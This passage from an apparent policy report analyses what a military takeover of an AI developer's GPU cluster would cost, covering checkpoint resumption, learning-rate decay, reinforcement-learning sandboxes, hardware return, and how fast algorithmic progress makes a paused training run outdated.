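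This kind of rescue depends on people who know the run well. Reflection had two people on call throughout Beam's training and recorded every failure in a shared logbook. After a long military loan, some of those people may have moved to other projects, so keeping the logbook would be almost as important as keeping the checkpoint.

### Stopping during the learning-rate decay

A run that stops while its learning rate is falling can resume from the same point if nothing else changes. Resuming is difficult if the owner changes the length of the run, for instance because fewer chips are available afterwards.

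Suppose the learning rate is scheduled to fall in a straight line from its peak at step 50,000 to zero at step 100,000. At step 60,000 it is at 80 per cent of the peak. If the owner then shortens the run to 80,000 steps and the software recalculates the line, the rate immediately drops to 67 per cent. If the owner instead lengthens the run to 150,000 steps, the rate rises to 90 per cent and disturbs weights that had begun to settle. Engineers can avoid the jump by starting the new line at the current rate.

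Even a completed learning-rate decay can be reversed, as it was for Marin's smaller model. The team lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, then found it had more time on its chips. It raised the rate again over 2,000 steps and trained on new data. The team had expected a large spike in the loss, but the loss rose only briefly and then settled slightly below its level before the decay.

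### Using a half-trained model

A government could run the interrupted model on the same chips without further training, but a model in the middle of training usually performs worse than its training so far would allow, because a high learning rate keeps disturbing the weights. A short period of further training with a falling learning rate fixes much of this.

At the end of its first decay, Marin's smaller model had been trained on little more than a third of its eventual training text. It scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.4 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It could continue a text but had not yet learned to follow a user's instructions, and it scored 9.2 per cent on a test of that ability.

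The decay also takes time. Early on, Marin typically spent a tenth of its steps on decays, but the decay before these tests used about a quarter as many tokens as all the training before it. At those proportions, a run stopped at day 45 would need roughly 5 to 12 more days on the cluster. The developer would then have to train the model to follow instructions and use tools. Reflection spent about four weeks on Beam's main stage of reinforcement learning.

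A military user would therefore nearly always do better with the developer's previous finished model. Finishing the interrupted model early makes more sense for an owner who expects to lose the cluster for years. The owner should still keep the checkpoint from before the decay, in case it gets the cluster back sooner.

### Reinforcement learning and its live environments

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Many of these tasks take place in sandboxes, which are temporary, isolated computers with their own files and programs. If training stops halfway through a task, an ordinary checkpoint doesn't include the contents of the sandbox.

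Beam's main campaign used about 10,500 GPUs and made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about 150,000 an hour. Its sandboxes ran on more than 20 clusters across four regions and two companies' clouds. Reflection would have had to restart any attempt lost partway through from the original prompt. If an attempt lasts an hour on average, a sudden stop would waste about 150,000 partial attempts, or 0.15 per cent of the total. If the government can wait, the operator can avoid this loss by starting no new attempts and letting the current ones finish.

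Restarting is more complicated than in ordinary training because the trainer, the model copies that attempt tasks, and the sandboxes all have to reconnect. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that monitoring software can treat a normal wait for a tool's answer as a fault and restart the job endlessly. After a long pause, the websites and software packages that a task uses may also have changed. Reflection can direct package requests to stored copies, which would keep at least the packages the same.

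This stage also offers an easier way to lend chips. About 80 per cent of the machines in Beam's campaign were running inference to produce attempts. A government could borrow some of them without stopping the run, though training would be slower because the trainer would get fewer attempts per hour.

### Returning the cluster to its owner

Before the owner can resume training, the government has to move its users elsewhere and remove its data. The steps below are for a hall of 12,500 GPUs, and the times are rough estimates.

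1. The operator stops accepting new requests and lets current ones finish. Typed questions take under a minute, but an agent may have many hours of work left, so the government has to set a deadline or save the agent's files.
2. Staff copy the results and records to an accredited site and check that the copies are readable.
3. Technicians turn off the servers and remove the drives. At four GPUs per server, the hall has 3,125 servers. If each takes ten minutes, 20 technicians need about 26 hours.
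4. Engineers install new drives and clean software, then reconnect the hall to the training network. This could take days or weeks.
5. The owner tests every server, restores the checkpoint and resumes.

Drives that have held secret data normally can't go back to the owner, even after being overwritten, because solid-state drives keep spare copies of data in areas that ordinary software can't reach. With eight drives per server, the hall would need 25,000 replacements. The government could avoid most of these replacements by removing the owner's drives first and keeping its data on its own storage.

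The GPUs and processors can usually go back. But the small chips on their boards that store firmware, the basic software that starts the machine, keep their contents without power, unlike GPU memory. Inspectors would have to check or rewrite these chips to remove secrets and make sure nobody had tampered with them.

The owner has its own reason to test the hardware, because a faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without crashing, and the gradient exchange spreads them to every copy of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such errors occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Reflection tests each repaired or new server for two to two and a half hours. The owner could test all the servers in a hall at once, so testing would take less than a day if few failed.

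A chip can pass the test and still be faulty, since ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such faults. Engineers can also repeat the last several steps before the stopping point and compare the losses. Wan and colleagues describe this as a way to check new code, because the repeated losses should match the old ones bit for bit. On different chips, small rounding differences are normal, so engineers would look for a steady drift instead. If they find one, they can look for the cause and restart from the same checkpoint.

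## What a pause costs as months pass

A paused training run loses value because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. At the rate researchers estimated in 2024, restarting a half-finished run from scratch would take less computing than finishing it after about eight months. At the faster rate that is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, that point comes in less than four months. Losing a cluster can also delay the experiments needed to develop the next model, which use far more of a developer's computing than the final training run does.

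### How fast the needed computing falls

Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, training procedures and data. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than the older GPT-3 on the MMLU knowledge test, although both took the same amount of computing to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses such comparisons to estimate a two- to five-fold improvement a year.

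In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared language models of different ages and sizes and found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two other sources gave almost the same rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) got threefold from the falling price of running models. That price differs from the cost of training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

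Most newer estimates are faster. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, including gains from the later stages of training. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach an ability another model already has halves every two months. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

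The range is so wide because few developers publish how much computing they use. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth as much computing for training. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that the computing needed to train a model of the same performance falls by a factor of 244 million every year.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill 2025) raises a subtler problem with the 2024 method. Developers choose the size of a training run partly based on how good their methods are, and outsiders can't observe all of those methods, so the analysis may attribute progress to the wrong cause. Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated, which would lengthen the eight months to six years.

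### How much of the gain depends on scale

Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In a run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result. With 30 times as many operations, it needed 26 times less.

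The researchers then extrapolated to runs of 10²³ operations and attributed 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to improvements of this kind. Most of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes are several years old, so any large run a government might interrupt already benefits from them. If nobody made a comparable advance during the pause, a fresh run of the same size would be only slightly cheaper than the old one, and the checkpoint would keep its value for years.

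But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the result depends on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The researchers also didn't test the effect of better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is probably a more convincing explanation than scale. Progress while a run is paused is therefore likely, but it may come unevenly, and six months might bring a few small improvements or one big one.

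### Resuming or starting again

The following model is illustrative and leaves out a great deal. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every D months, and that a developer has finished a fraction x of a training run when the government takes the cluster for P months.

- Finishing the old run takes 1 − x of the original computing.
- A new run with the latest methods takes 2^(−P/D) of it.
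- Resuming is cheaper only while 1 − x is less than 2^(−P/D).

If a quarter of the run is finished, resuming it still requires three-quarters of the original computing. With D = 8, a new run started after a 3.3-month pause requires the same amount. The table gives this break-even point for other cases.

| Yearly fall in needed computing | D | 25% finished | 50% finished | 90% finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
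| Twofold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 5 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| About threefold (2024 estimate) | 8 months | 3.3 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 2.1 months | 0.9 months | 2.1 months | 7 months |

A 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs has 108 million GPU-hours left at its halfway point. After a four-month pause with D = 8, a new run would take 153 million, so resuming would save 45 million, worth about $236 million at the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX. After a year, a new run would take only 76 million and would be cheaper than resuming.

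A short war does little damage by this measure. After a pause of 38 days, the length of the air campaign against Iran, resuming the run is worthwhile if the developer had finished at least 10 per cent of it, or 21 per cent if progress is tenfold a year. In the 180-day fight the Pentagon is also preparing for, the thresholds are 40 and 68 per cent.

The Rundown AI reports a much shorter pause at OpenAI, which disclosed in August 2026 that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards. With D = 8, a two-week pause makes a new run only 4 per cent cheaper.

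### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that the developer resumes with the old methods. In practice, engineers can use better text for the second half of a run, change the learning rate, and apply the newest reinforcement learning at the end. They can't easily change how the language model splits text into tokens or how many layers it has. If a resumed run can use half of the progress made during the pause, measured in halvings of the compute needed, the break-even time doubles, and a half-finished run stays worth resuming for 16 months instead of eight. If it could use all of the progress, resuming would always take less compute than starting over.

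The cause of progress therefore matters. If most progress comes from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, developers can add much of it to an old run. A new model design is harder to add, although the Marin project changed its design partway through a run and recovered quickly.

Two other corrections shorten the time. First, a run's methods start to age when the developer settles on them, before the run begins. A 90-day run is already 45 days behind at its halfway point, so the eight months shrink to about six and a half. Second, a new run can use newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys grows about 35% a year. If old software keeps the paused run on old chips while a new run can use better ones, the effective halving time falls from 8 months to 6.2. If both runs can use newer chips, the comparison hardly changes.

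D depends on who loses chips. Researchers need computing to find better methods, partly because some ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If every developer lost half its research chips and kept its staff, progress would run at 73 per cent of its former speed (0.5 to the power 0.45), and D would lengthen from 8 months to 11. If they lost nine-tenths, D would be almost two years.

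If a government took chips from the whole industry, every paused training run would therefore become outdated more slowly. If it took them from only one company, rivals would keep finding new methods, many of which would eventually spread. That company's paused run would become outdated almost as fast as before, and the company would contribute less to the field's progress.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

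The newest evidence suggests that each month of a pause now gives up more progress than it used to. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On a benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

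METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, so software progress must have more than doubled. Suppose training computing grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, and that benchmark scores rise by the same amount for each doubling of computing or of efficiency. An eight-month halving time adds 1.5 doublings a year, bringing the total to 3.5. If the total rises to 7 and computing still supplies 2, software has to supply 5, which makes D about 2.4 months. With the 1.4 figure, D is about 4 months. On these assumptions, a half-finished run would lose its advantage in 2.4 to 4 months, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess for the industry.

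Readers can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The cause is also in dispute. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because he thinks Anthropic also increased its research computing. If he is right, taking research chips away would slow the company more than METR's figure implies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asks, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, whether Anthropic has simply made the same jump that OpenAI's models made a year earlier, in 2024, with large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's pace has still doubled but needn't keep rising. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams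 Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The longest sensible run

Even without a war, a training run can be too long. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a developer with a fixed deadline. An early start gives the run more time, while a late start gives it better chips and methods. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g, as *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that disputes the conclusion, sets out. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the calculation is:

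- g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 a year
- 12 months ÷ 1.40 = 8.6 months

Epoch AI's range for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms yield a tenfold gain each year, the same formula gives only 4.6 months. Like the simple model above, this result is weakened by the assumption that a developer can't bring new methods into a run that has already started.

A three-month training run with a six-month interruption takes nine months, slightly more than the limit. If the developer lost the cluster halfway through, the run's methods would be seven and a half months old when the cluster came back. Finishing the run would then take 50 per cent of the original computing, and starting again with newer methods would take 52 per cent, so the first 45 days of training would have achieved almost nothing. A developer that expects to lose its cluster should therefore choose a run it can finish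 first, or use the time for experiments or serving customers.

### What developers use their chips for

Final training runs use a small share of a developer's computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of released models with what three companies spent on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at China's Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on test runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Shares of actual computation may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

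Serving customers is the other big use. In 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's finance chief says in Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) that the company moves its chips freely between developing models, internal use and serving customers.

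OpenAI's 2025 split and its 2024 share for final runs together suggest that a developer uses roughly 50 per cent of its chips for serving, 45 per cent for experiments and other research, and 5 per cent for final runs. The table assumes that the developer takes chips from experiments before taking any from serving or its final run. The last column uses Tadepalli's formula and keeps the number of researchers constant.

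| Government takes | Serving | Experiments | Final runs | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 45 | 5 | 100% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 5 | 95% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 5 | 66% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Diverting 5 per cent of a fleet the size of OpenAI's in 2025 would supply the equivalent of 85,000 H100s. The company would postpone some experiments, and customers might not notice. The 3,000 GPUs in the pessimistic estimate for Maven would be less than 0.2 per cent of the fleet.

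If the company diverted 30 per cent of its computing capacity, two-thirds of its experiments would stop. The current model would still come out on time, but the next one would suffer because its developers would have tested far fewer ideas. The company could keep the experiments running by cutting service to customers instead, but it would lose 60 per cent of its serving capacity and probably much of the revenue that pays for its chips.

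The formula may understate the damage to research, because AI systems now do some of the research and need chips to do it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's R&D computing in one week of July. Safety work took about half as much. A company rushing to finish its next model might be tempted to cut safety work first.

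Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose deliberately moving chips from research to serving to slow AI development. In their example, the share of computing used for research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent. By Tadepalli's formula, this would slow progress to 58 per cent of its former speed. A large military diversion of chips could have much the same effect, even if no one chose it as a policy on AI.

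A total diversion leaves the developer with no chips for its training run, its experiments or its customers. Its income stops while its rent and salaries continue, and its researchers may leave for companies that still have chips. By the end of a year, these losses might be greater than the loss of the checkpoint.

The developer can protect its final run in this way only if the government leaves the campus where the run is under way alone.

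Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Governments could therefore take serving capacity from other cloud customers before turning to the frontier developers, which would leave the largest training runs alone. However, many of those customers' chips are outside the United States or in clusters too small for the biggest jobs.

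### Older chips and rivals who keep going

The owner also gets back an older cluster. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, a cluster that spends a year on military work loses about a quarter of its value relative to new hardware. Fair payment should cover this loss as well as the lost training time.

Rivals would keep expanding during the pause. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's is growing threefold per year. At three- to fourfold annual growth, a rival would be spending 1.7 to 2 times as much on compute after six months. The company that had lent its cluster could order more chips too, but they take time to arrive, and it might have less income to pay for them.

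A company can recover some of the ground it loses during a pause with fairly little computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a developer with less computing to keep up: invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking them. MIRI's sixtyfold estimate, which concerns catching up with existing abilities, suggests that a company returning from a long pause could reach the level it had been aiming for with a small fraction of the original computing, though its competitors would probably be selling something better by then.

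### The Pentagon's interest in xAI's training

The US government has argued in court that interrupting a commercial developer's training would harm the armed forces. In June 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit against the Mississippi power plant that supplies xAI's data centres. Stanley wrote in his supporting statement that closing the plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train future versions of Grok. If xAI could not keep improving the model, he said, the department's ability to carry out its mission and keep pace with adversaries "will be impaired", as Terrill reports. He also credited Grok with helping US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war.

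His statement supported the government's side in a lawsuit and did not quantify the harm. SpaceX had also given up Colossus 1 a month earlier, so it evidently thought it could spare a lot of computing power.

Still, the argument applies just as well to a military takeover. If the Pentagon borrowed the cluster where xAI was training the next Grok, it would gain chips now but wait longer for a better model. For a five-week war, that could easily be a good trade, particularly if xAI's existing model was good enough. In a war lasting a year or more, the Pentagon would probably want the newer model before the fighting ended, and would do better to take chips xAI was using to serve ordinary customers.
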